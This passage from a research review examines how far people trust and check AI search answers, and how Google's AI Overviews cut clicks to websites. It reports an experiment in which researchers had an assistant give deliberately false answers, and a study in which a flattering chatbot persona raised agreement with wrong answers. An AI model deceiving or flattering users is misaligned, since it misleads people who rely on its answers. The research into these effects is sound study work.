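Half of the people in the Reuters Institute survey who had seen AI answers said they trusted them. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, based on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults, gives a similar figure of 53%. In Britain, according to YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries*, 42% found the summaries trustworthy and 35% did not.

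The lowest figure comes from YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information* (2026), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Among those who search online, 28% trusted information from an AI assistant, compared with 70% for a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*.

| Survey | What people rated | Who answered | Share who trust it |
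|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | AI summaries in search | US adults who had seen them | 53% |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | AI answers in search | People in six countries who had seen them | 50% |
| YouGov, 2025 | AI summaries in search | British adults | 42% |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | ChatGPT | All respondents in six countries | 29% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Information from an AI assistant | US online searchers | 28% |

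Much of the spread comes from who is counted. The Reuters Institute's 50% leaves out everyone who had not seen an AI answer in the past week or didn't know whether they had. About 27% of all respondents had seen AI answers and trusted them. Many of the other 73% had no recent experience to judge from, so they were not all distrustful. The 29% for ChatGPT is low because the total includes people who had never heard of it.

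Measured trust also depends on the answers a survey offers. The Reuters Institute let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI answers, and between a quarter and a third did so. In Pew's survey, 53% had "at least some" trust and 46% had little or none, which left almost nobody in the middle. Only 6% trusted the summaries a lot, so reports of the Pew survey could give very different impressions depending on whether they quote the 53% or the 6%.

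The two figures are also for different products, 28% for AI assistants and 70% for search engines. An AI Overview is both, so neither figure shows how much people trust it. If people think of it as part of Google, their trust may be closer to 70%.

Respondents to the Reuters Institute survey often gave speed and convenience as reasons for trusting AI answers, though neither affects whether an answer is right. Others said AI draws on vast amounts of information. Many described their trust as conditional and said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere. A third of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked on the links, and 28% said rarely or never. People who trusted the answers were more likely to say they clicked regularly (46%) than people who distrusted them (20%). Many of those who trusted the answers may be clicking to read more, or may have come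 to trust the answers because the links supported them.

How often people say they check AI answers also depends on what the survey asks. In YouGov's American survey, only 17% of people who search with AI said they typically stop once they have its answer. But Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 58% of heavy AI users had acted on AI advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Both can be true, since a person who usually checks may skip it once a week. Acting on unchecked advice isn't always overreliance either, because the advice may have been correct or about something minor, such as what to cook for dinner. Recorded clicks are better evidence of what people do than either survey.

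### Would knowing the error rate be enough?

Mishra suggests that people who think AI looks up verified facts are likely to trust it too much. This is plausible, but his figures cover only what people believe and don't measure whether they accept wrong answers. A direct test would give the same mix of right and wrong answers to people who think AI uses a database and people who think it guesses the next word, then compare how many wrong answers each group accepts.

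The Copilot study is some evidence that understanding how these tools work is not enough to make people check sources. Its participants knew about hallucination and roughly understood retrieval, but they mostly did not open the links. Seymour and colleagues also cite research in which explanations increased people's trust in AI systems even when the explanations were wrong. In another study they cite, people completed tasks more successfully after seeing how other users had worded their requests than after reading an explanation of how the system worked. Neither the examples nor the explanation improved their understanding of the system much.

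People rely sensibly on many things they cannot explain. Few people could describe how meteorologists produce a forecast, but most know roughly how far to trust one because they have seen many forecasts turn out right or wrong. Users rarely get such feedback on AI answers. For example, someone who reads the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum will probably never learn that it was wrong.

A published error rate could partly make up for this. Checking an answer is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance the answer is wrong, *q* is the chance a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on it, and *c* is the effort of checking. Suppose *p* is 9%, the rate Oumi found for AI Overviews on obscure facts, and a check catches half of all errors. A one-minute check is then worthwhile if a wrong answer would waste more than about 22 minutes. By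 this test, the year a museum opened is rarely worth checking, while a dose of warfarin would be worth checking even if only one answer in a thousand were wrong.

*p* varies a lot. The broadcasters' journalists found accuracy problems in news replies more than twice as often as Oumi found wrong answers, and a liver-test range can be right for one reader and wrong for another. A single average would therefore make people check too much on some subjects and too little on others. To adjust it, they need to know a little about how the system works, such as that it may draw on an outdated page, or that it cannot allow for a reader's sex or laboratory if it doesn't have those details. It would also be useful to know that a program has just written the text from pages it may have misread, and that no person has checked it. They do not need to know about next-word prediction.

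Google's warning that AI Overviews can make mistakes applies equally to every Overview, so it doesn't help users decide which to check. Seymour and colleagues propose more specific help, such as a button that runs the prompt in an ordinary search engine, or marks that show where the system has low confidence. The marks would be useful only if the system had low confidence where it was wrong. If a model assigned a high probability to the wrong river near Goldsboro, the answer would carry no mark, and readers who had learned to look for marks would have less reason to check it than they do now.

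## Do citations make people trust AI answers, and do people check them?

Interviews with Copilot users suggested that links increase trust. Experiments have tested this by showing some people an answer with links and others the same answer without them. In the largest such experiment, links raised trust slightly, and replacing one of them with an invalid link made no measurable difference. In other experiments, people had to make a choice or answer a question, and many accepted a wrong AI answer they could have checked.

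### The same nine answers with different labels

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024, shortly before Google released AI Overviews to the general public in the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. They took the answers to nine queries from Google's test version of the feature. Five queries were policy debates, such as "Will increased gun control lead to more or less crime?", and four were ordinary searches, such as "how often do adults need vaccines".

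The researchers randomly divided participants into six groups, and everyone read all nine answers. One group saw plain text labelled as written by AI. Another saw the same text styled as a featured snippet and labelled as not written by AI. The other four groups knew that the text came from AI, and each saw one additional feature: links, coloured marks for uncertainty, the percentage of users who had found such answers helpful, or an introductory explanation of how the system works.

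Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was, and the average of these five ratings was their trust score. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Change to the answer | Trust (points) | Willingness to share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search label instead of AI label | +0.04 | +0.14 |
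| Links added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One link invalid instead of all valid | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Uncertainty marks added | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Negative user feedback instead of positive | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Explanation of the system added | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the difference of 0.04 points is weak evidence for this. Their main analysis treats the nine ratings from each person as independent, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. As a check, they randomly reshuffled people between the groups 500 times, and 27% of the reshuffles produced a difference this large. The drop in willingness to share passed the same check. The experiment also compared two labels on a single block of text, so it does not measure how much people trust a list of results from different websites.

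The effect of links passed the check but was small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). User feedback had more than twice the effect, even though the researchers had picked the percentages at random.

### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral tested invalid citations by replacing one link in some answers. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. The margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.05 points unlikely, so answers with a bad link probably kept at least half of the trust that links had added.

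This is good evidence that people overlook one bad link, but weaker evidence about an answer whose sources were all invented, because the other links still worked. Li and Aral left two of the nine answers out of this comparison because Google's original versions were faulty. The answer on fighting inflation included measures against deflation and cited an article about deflation. Adding the links still raised people's trust in that answer.

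Participants probably opened few of the links. Those who had links made about one more click for every three answers than those who didn't, and spent six seconds longer on each page. The count includes clicks anywhere on the page, so some of these may not have been on links. People spent the most time on their first answer, but even there a bad link did not measurably reduce their trust.

College graduates, people who worked in technology, frequent users of AI and Republicans trusted the AI answers more than others did. Links had a larger effect on people without a degree, people outside the technology industry and Democrats. Li and Aral describe these three groups, along with people who have little experience of AI, as especially vulnerable to a "veneer of rigor". But the effect of links did not differ significantly with how often people used AI, so their results do not support including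 inexperienced users. A higher rating is also not in itself a sign of vulnerability, because much of the text was accurate.

The main limitation is that participants rated text and did not have to act on it. Many queries were also about disputed policies, where it is hard to say how much trust is too much, so testing for overreliance requires tasks with a right answer.

### Choosing a car with a wrong answer

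In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and had to pick the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave them either a search engine or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links.

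The AI tool cut the average time per task from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four tasks, people chose correctly about 95% of the time with the AI tool and about 92% with the search engine, a difference that could be due to chance. The fifth task included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that task, only 47% of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% with the search engine.

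All 51 people with the AI tool chose the car that its answers favoured. Thirty asked only one question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and followed it. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's question unchanged, while most of the seven who got a correct answer had reworded it. Eleven people made at least four queries, got correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again about either car. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so the people the AI tool misled apparently didn't realise it.

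The harm from this overreliance depends on how often the answers are wrong. If 9% of answers were wrong, as Oumi found for AI Overviews on obscure facts, a loss of 46 percentage points on those answers would lower average accuracy by about four points. Many people would accept that loss to halve the time they spend on a minor choice. The model is also several generations old, and the tool gave no links to help people check its answers.

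### Watching the video or asking the assistant

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, tested how people use an AI assistant when they also have its source. In three rounds, 917 people from the United States and Britain answered questions about short news and history videos, such as what the thieves dropped during the 2025 Louvre robbery. A control group had only the videos. The others could also ask an assistant built on Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the videos. In the final round, the researchers instructed the assistant to give some participants plausible but false answers.

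Participants often skipped the part of the video that contained the answer. Among those who skipped it, accuracy was 27 to 35 percentage points higher with a helpful assistant than in the control group. The deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by 29 points for short videos and about 33 for long ones, to around 20%. The two effects were similar in size because most people repeated whatever the assistant told them.

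Accuracy fell much less, by 5 to 9 points, among people who had watched the relevant part of the video. Participants chose what to watch, so this difference may partly reflect how careful they were. But watching probably did protect them, because the video contained the correct answer.

Participants rated their certainty at about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one. A minority seem to have noticed something wrong. For short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of questions when it was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. For long videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%.

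Participants received two rounds of accurate answers before the deceptive ones, and they used the assistant more and watched less as the rounds went on. Møller and colleagues say their results reflect trust built up through the earlier help. The experiment is therefore a fair model of a service that is usually right, though an assistant that suddenly gives false answers to nearly every question is much worse than an ordinary search product.

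### Some people always check and others never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied when people check AI answers by recording which web pages 199 participants opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot answer that included working links, and a button that opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other source. The chatbot, which was based on GPT-4.1, was wrong on half of the questions.

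Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Checking therefore depended more on the person than on the question. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to open other sources. Participants checked no more often when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

The links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. People who wanted to check an answer mostly ran their own search. An independent page can help them discover that the chatbot's source was wrong, but they can't tell whether the cited page supports the answer without opening it.

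Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people measurably more accurate. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which websites disagree. One question was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The expected answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia list ranked Venezuela higher. Searching would probably help more with simpler facts.

People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI sources than usual. The people who favoured these tools may therefore have been better at the task already. Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools as a way to check answers, but their data do not show that it works.

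The researchers also randomly gave half of the participants a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it, although the true increase could be anywhere from 8% to nearly fourfold. The estimate for correct answers was almost the same size, so warmth may well increase agreement whether or not the answer is right. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because only that one was statistically significant.

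These people probably checked more than most users do. They had agreed to install a browser extension that recorded their activity, and many others left the study when they learned it was required.

### How people can distrust AI and still rely on it

In surveys, people report limited trust in AI, which seems inconsistent with experiments in which they readily follow wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on errors by AI advisers, distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. People can do any of these without the others.

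People can rely fully on an AI tool they only partly trust, because many decisions require picking one option. Suppose someone choosing between two cars thinks the tool has only a 60% chance of being right. Unless they have other evidence, they should still follow its recommendation every time. They would report little trust in a survey but show complete reliance in an experiment. Their low trust can affect the outcome only if it leads them to check the tool's answer.

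Checking takes time, and most AI answers are right, so even a sceptical person has reason not to check when little is at stake. Wrong answers also look much like right ones, and most people in the video experiment had nothing to compare the false answers with, which helps explain why they remained confident.

In Yazan's experiment, people who generally trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with wrong answers and less likely to check. But the difference in attention can be very small. In Li and Aral's data, people spent about one second less on the page for each additional point of trust.

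Blanchard and colleagues point out that nearly all studies measure reliance, but few measure scepticism directly. So it is often unclear whether people never doubted an answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Each case needs a different remedy. A warning might help people who had no doubts, but people who already doubt an answer need an easier way to check it.

### Source passages and AI-written explanations

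Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways to help people check AI answers. They gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. Participants judged each answer using the full article, three passages that a search program had matched to the answer, or an explanation written by a language model.

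People accepted 71.5% of the answers when they had the full article, 64.7% with the passages and 86.5% with the explanation. Since about 70% of the answers were correct, people with explanations accepted too many. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this hides a large difference in the kinds of mistakes they made. The published averages allow an estimate of how people treated right and wrong answers:

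| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | about 91% | about 74% | 86% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | about 84% | about 81% | 83% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | about 98% | about 40% | 81% |

People who were given explanations missed more than half of the errors. They also gave higher trust ratings to the AI that produced the answers, but they did not trust the explanations more than other groups trusted the passages or articles.

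The passages probably helped because they gave people evidence without telling them whether the answer was correct. If an answer said a study took place in Canada and none of the passages mentioned Canada, readers had a reason to reject it. But readers also rejected some correct answers, perhaps because three passages did not always contain enough information. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, accuracy was highest with the full text, though the difference between the full text and the passages could be due to chance.

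The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. In some cases the model still explained why an answer was wrong. Explanations that give the evidence for and against an answer might mislead fewer people. Irons and colleagues note that such explanations have reduced overreliance in other research without eliminating it.

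The best aid also depends on how common errors are. If only 9% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those shown explanations would judge about 93% of answers correctly, compared with 84% for those shown passages. But the explanation group would score higher mainly because they accepted nearly every answer, and they would still miss most of the errors. Passages are the better choice where one missed error could do serious harm.

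For AI search, this suggests showing the supporting passage beside a claim, so that readers don't have to open a page and search for it. It also helps explain why links raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in research cited by Blanchard and colleagues. A link can reassure people even if they never open it, but they have to read the source for it to reveal a mistake.

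General warnings that AI makes mistakes have weaker effects. The review describes a study in which a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Specific information looks more promising, since people in another study caught more errors in three kinds of task after reading descriptions of where the system tended to fail.

### Why marking uncertainty lowers trust but can improve decisions

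Li and Aral found that uncertainty marks lowered trust by 0.16 points and concluded that this happened whether the system's confidence was high or low. Their design does not fully support that conclusion, because nobody saw an answer with only high-confidence marks. Some answers had green marks on statements that search results supported and orange marks on doubtful ones, and others had only orange marks.

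Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange marks than for those with both colours. If each person saw roughly equal numbers of the two versions, the orange-only answers account for nearly all of the drop in trust compared with unmarked answers. That drop may have been sensible, since the researchers used orange to mark claims for which they found conflicting evidence online. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so it is unclear whether they doubted the marked claims or everything around them.

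Spatharioti and colleagues tested coloured marks in a second car-choice experiment, in which all 120 participants used an AI tool based on the older model GPT-3. One group saw red marks on measurements to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less, another saw these and green marks on the other measurements, and a control group saw no marks. In the task designed to produce a wrong answer, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

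The marks worked by making people ask again. Most people in the control group decided after one query, while most of those who saw marks made at least two. On average, people rated the tool's reliability slightly lower with marks (3.8 and 4.0 out of 5) than without (4.1), but these differences could be due to chance.

The two experiments are therefore compatible. Marks may make an answer seem a little less trustworthy and still lead to much better decisions, because people learn which part to check. A company that judged marks only by users' trust ratings would see the slight drop in trust but miss the improvement in decisions.

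The benefit is probably smaller in practice than in this experiment, because a real system may repeat its mistake when asked again. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult task, so anyone who asked again could get the right figures. Even so, more than 40% of people who saw marks chose the wrong car, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

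## A field experiment that removed AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, removed AI Overviews from Google Search for some people during their everyday browsing. In the experiments on trust, by contrast, researchers picked the questions and people knew that someone was studying their answers. Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews cut clicks to other websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. People who saw no overviews were just as satisfied with Google as people who did.

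AI answers depend on websites that need those clicks for readers and income. There is now strong evidence that overviews reduce clicks, but their effect on what people publish is still mostly a prediction.

### A browser extension with three settings

In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer that they used for more than surveys. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people began the screening and 1,065 entered the study. The researchers excluded 19 people whose job was rating search results for Google.

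Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. It left Google unchanged for 396 randomly chosen people. For another 374, it deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of the people with normal or overview-free search later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, which suggests that few of them can have changed their behaviour because they guessed the study's purpose.

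The researchers' preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), called for about 1,500 participants. The study had fewer, but this matters little for the main result, because the pilot suggested that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks.

### The arithmetic of lost clicks

Google prepared an overview for about 42% of searches, including those where the extension then hid it. The researchers could therefore compare the same kinds of search with and without an overview. The April draft gives these averages:

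| | Normal Google | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches, overview triggered | 72% | 54% |
| Organic clicks per search, no overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches, no overview triggered | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 0.23 per search from a baseline of 0.61, a drop of 38%. The share of zero-click searches rose by 18 percentage points, or a third. The researchers revised their analysis in June, and *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports 39.8% fewer organic clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches.

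When Google had no overview to show, the extension changed nothing, and the groups differed by only 0.03 clicks, which could be due to chance. If people in the overview-free group were slightly more likely to click anyway, subtracting that gap would lower the effect from 38% to about a third.

Across all searches, including those that didn't trigger an overview, users averaged 0.52 clicks per search with normal Google and 0.64 with overviews hidden, or about 19% fewer clicks with normal Google. This figure is more relevant for a website that gets visitors from every kind of search, and the loss will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

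In a separate experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues with 1,100 participants, removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click by 8.8 percentage points, as Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research*. This is close to the 10-point increase for all searches in Agarwal and Sen's data.

### Which clicks disappear

Nearly all of the lost clicks came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where Google placed more than four-fifths of them. Hiding these overviews raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, and the top-ranked result gained the most. Hiding overviews further down made no difference. Moving overviews down from the top might therefore return many clicks to websites, but the experiment didn't test this because Google chose the positions. Google may put overviews lower on searches where people want a particular website and would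 click anyway.

In the revised analysis, AI Overviews reduced clicks by about 0.26 per search for information. PPC Land reports no reliable difference for searches aimed at buying something or reaching a known site, though there were fewer of these searches. Clicks on advertisements stayed at about 0.02 per search, so Google apparently lost no advertising clicks even though websites lost visitors. However, advertising clicks are so rare that the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

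Overviews reduced clicks more among people who had described themselves as comfortable with AI tools (by about 0.28 per search) than among others (0.15). They also reduced clicks by 0.19 per search among people who reported less trust in AI-generated information, and the difference between this group and more trusting people could be due to chance.

Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people with and without AI Overviews in time on the page or in the share of visits that ended almost at once. This doesn't fit Google's argument that the clicks that remain with overviews are "higher quality". If overviews mainly eliminated pointless visits, people who had them should have made longer visits on average, and a smaller share of those visits should have ended with the back button. The study did not measure purchases or subscriptions, so overviews could still send websites a higher share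 of paying customers.

### What unchanged satisfaction can show

At the end of the study, people with and without overviews rated Google almost identically, at around 4 out of 5, for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The opinion article *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) has the claim that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing" in its headline.

The survey shows only that losing the overviews for two weeks didn't noticeably bother these people, and that hardly any of them realised the overviews had gone. If overviews were a great improvement, more people would probably have missed them. But participants were rating Google as a whole, and most of their searches would have had no overview anyway. Saving 20 seconds on a few dozen searches might not change a rating out of five. In the car-choice experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, an AI tool halved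 the time people needed, and a survey like this could miss that kind of benefit.

The ratings also don't show whether the overviews were accurate, and Agarwal and Sen did not check. Their data show that in about 18 of every 100 searches with an overview, people opened no website but would have opened one without the overview. If 9% of those answers were wrong, as Oumi found for obscure facts, fewer than two of every 100 searches with an overview would have both a wrong answer and a lost visit, and some of those visits would not have revealed the error.

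The participants were 38 years old on average, searched often and used desktop computers. Overviews may be more useful on a phone, where comparing several pages takes more effort, or to people who find long pages hard to read. Two weeks is also too short for people to learn which questions the overviews answer badly. Researchers could test the benefit directly by giving people questions with known answers, then measuring how long they took and how many they got right.

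### Sending every search to AI Mode

Many participants whom the extension redirected to AI Mode left the study early. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added a different one that forces Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 on normal Google. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained.

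The people who remained also rated Google more than a point lower, out of five, for satisfaction and quality of information. Those who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so the average reaction including theirs was likely worse. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, AI Mode also lowered trust and satisfaction, and use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points.

Both experiments forced people into AI Mode even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence about people who choose AI Mode for a complicated question, but better evidence about what would happen if Google replaced its ordinary results page altogether.

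### Browsing records from 900 adults

Before these experiments, the best evidence on clicks came from Pew's records of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session, defined as leaving the browser for at least five seconds, after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

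The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers collected only the first three sources in each overview. They also saved the results pages only later, so they will have misclassified some searches. Google called the study's methodology flawed and its set of queries skewed.

A more basic difficulty is that Google tends to show overviews for questions, and people may click on fewer results when they ask questions anyway. Chapekis and colleagues addressed this in 2026 with a logistic regression, a model that estimates how the odds of a click vary with several factors at once. The model accounted for each query's length and form and for how often each person generally clicked. For a short query that wasn't a question, the odds of a click were about half as high when there was an overview. The gap was narrower for longer queries. The researchers make no causal claim, since a regression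 can adjust only for differences they measured.

The field experiment suggests that such differences were small. With normal Google, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks and other searches averaged 0.63, a gap of 40%. Browsing records alone could not establish how much of that gap the overviews caused. When the extension hid the overviews, the same kinds of search averaged 0.61 clicks, nearly as many as the rest. The overviews therefore caused most of the gap, and the same is probably true of the gap between Pew's 8% and 15%.

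The two studies differ greatly in how often people clicked. Pew recorded only what people did immediately after each visit to a results page, and used a nationally recruited panel instead of paid online participants. The relative drops in clicking are easier to compare and are similar, at 47% in Pew's data and 38% to 40% in the experiment.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

The share of visitors a website loses can differ from the 40% loss of clicks on searches with an overview. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the loss of visitors for Wikipedia, which publishes traffic figures for every article and covers the same subjects in many languages.

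They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose visits to the English article on volcanoes fell by 8% after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, while visits to the German article fell by 3%. They would attribute the extra fall of about 5% to the overviews, assuming the two articles would otherwise have followed the same trend.

The first version of the study, from February 2026, estimated the loss at about 15%. It compared all views of 52,262 English articles with views of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. In October the researchers replaced this with a much larger comparison against the German and French editions, and counted only visits from search engines. The estimated loss fell to 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French.

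The new estimate is better because it measures search visits directly and two separate comparisons give similar results. Its size still depends on which language is used for comparison. Compared with Japanese, over a shorter period, the same method gives a loss of 16.5%, which the researchers treat as evidence only of the effect's direction. Their tests also show that the German and French results would become uncertain if unrelated trends had made the languages diverge by more than about 40% of the largest such divergence before the launch. Faster growth in ChatGPT use among English speakers could be one such trend.

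A 5% loss is compatible with the field experiment because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and most searches had no overview at the time. If, for illustration, half of the site's search visits came from Americans and a fifth of those searches had an overview, a 38% loss on the affected searches would reduce total search visits by about 4%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that English Wikipedia gets about 100 million fewer search visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but a commercial site with the same drop in visits would lose $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month at typical advertising rates. The figure leaves out any further articles those readers would have gone on to visit.

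### Google's billions of clicks

Google responds to publishers by pointing to the clicks its AI features send to websites, which Pichai put at "billions" a week. He also said that AI Overviews and AI Mode lead people to search more.

Google could send websites billions of clicks and still send far fewer than it would without AI Overviews, so the total alone can't show how many clicks were lost. If 40% of Google's roughly 100 billion weekly searches had an overview and people everywhere clicked as often as those in the experiment, websites would get about 15 billion clicks a week from those searches, compared with about 25 billion without the overviews. This is only a rough guide because Pichai's figure includes AI Mode and counts clicks differently.

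The claim about extra searches is harder to test. In the experiment, people without overviews made about five fewer searches over two weeks than people with normal Google, who averaged 98. The margin of error was about 17 in either direction, so overviews may have increased searching somewhat. Any increase did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches that triggered an overview, people with normal Google clicked through to websites about 16 times, compared with 23 or 24 times for people without overviews. Two weeks of data would not show a rise in searching that builds up over months.

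Marketing firms' data show different trends in how often searches end without a click. Columbia Journalism Review cites Similarweb data in which the share of news searches without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched. AdExchanger reports Semrush data in which the zero-click rate for searches with AI Overviews fell from over 45% to 38% between January and October 2025. People may have been learning to use the links, or Google may have begun to show overviews on searches where people usually click, which would lower the zero-click rate even if each overview reduced clicks as much as before.

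Some websites get useful traffic from AI answers. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that removed itself from the features to see what it would lose. By comparison, links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks in the field experiment. The prospect of losing even this traffic may help explain why almost no websites withdrew once Google let them do so without a penalty in search, as reported in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026).

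### From lost visits to lost information

Researchers and publishers fear a cycle in which AI answers weaken the websites they rely on. Google's model generates its answers from web pages, and people who read the answers visit fewer of those pages. Publishers then earn less from advertising and subscriptions, and volunteer projects such as Wikipedia have fewer readers who might become editors. If people write fewer pages, or maintain them less well, later AI answers will be based on poorer material.

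Experiments have measured only one part of this cycle, the loss of visits. Evidence on income is weaker. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of premium publishers by the trade body Digital Content Next, in which visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported declines as gains. This kind of survey cannot separate the effect of AI Overviews from changes in Google's ranking or in the news itself.

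The same problem affects the best-known business failures. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews cannot explain the whole fall, because they launched in May 2024, more than halfway through that period. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". The timing fits better, but this is the company's own explanation rather than a measurement.

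Chatbots are unlikely to replace the missing visits. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to another website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The gap is smaller for people seeking information, because people also use ChatGPT to write or calculate. But websites funded by advertising, which depend most on visits, received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

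Nobody has yet shown that AI Overviews have reduced the amount or quality of information online. Aral and colleagues warn of "dramatic reductions in the incentives to create or report new information", but they present this as a possibility and call for more causal research. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that people contribute more to Wikipedia when they have a larger audience. They call the cycle potential and say their study does not estimate it.

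There is also some evidence against a general decline. Liu cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues which found that AI Overviews increased activity in the Reddit communities that the overviews can cite. People post on Reddit partly to talk to each other, which an overview cannot replace. The risk is probably greater for a local newspaper that pays a reporter to attend council meetings, since readers can get the main fact from an overview without the newspaper earning anything. A site that only rewrites other people's articles may lose just as many visits, but the public would lose much less if it closed.

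Researchers could use data that Wikipedia already publishes to test whether a drop in visits also leads to fewer edits and new editors. If the English articles that lost the most readers also started going longer without corrections, compared with the same articles in German and French, that would be the first direct evidence that AI answers were weakening a source they depend on.

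## What AI summaries do to opinions and to learning

People who stop at an AI answer read one account when they might have read several, which may affect what they think and how much they learn. In one experiment, a one-sided summary on a page of balanced search results moved people's views toward its side within minutes. In seven other experiments, people who learned about a subject from an AI summary wrote less substantial advice about it than people who learned from web pages. It is much less certain that these effects last or change what the public as a whole believes.

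### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues recruited 2,004 American adults in April 2025. Each person saw a mock results page for a question such as "what should I know about raw milk?" The other topics were fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order. Four covered benefits, four covered harms and four were neutral.

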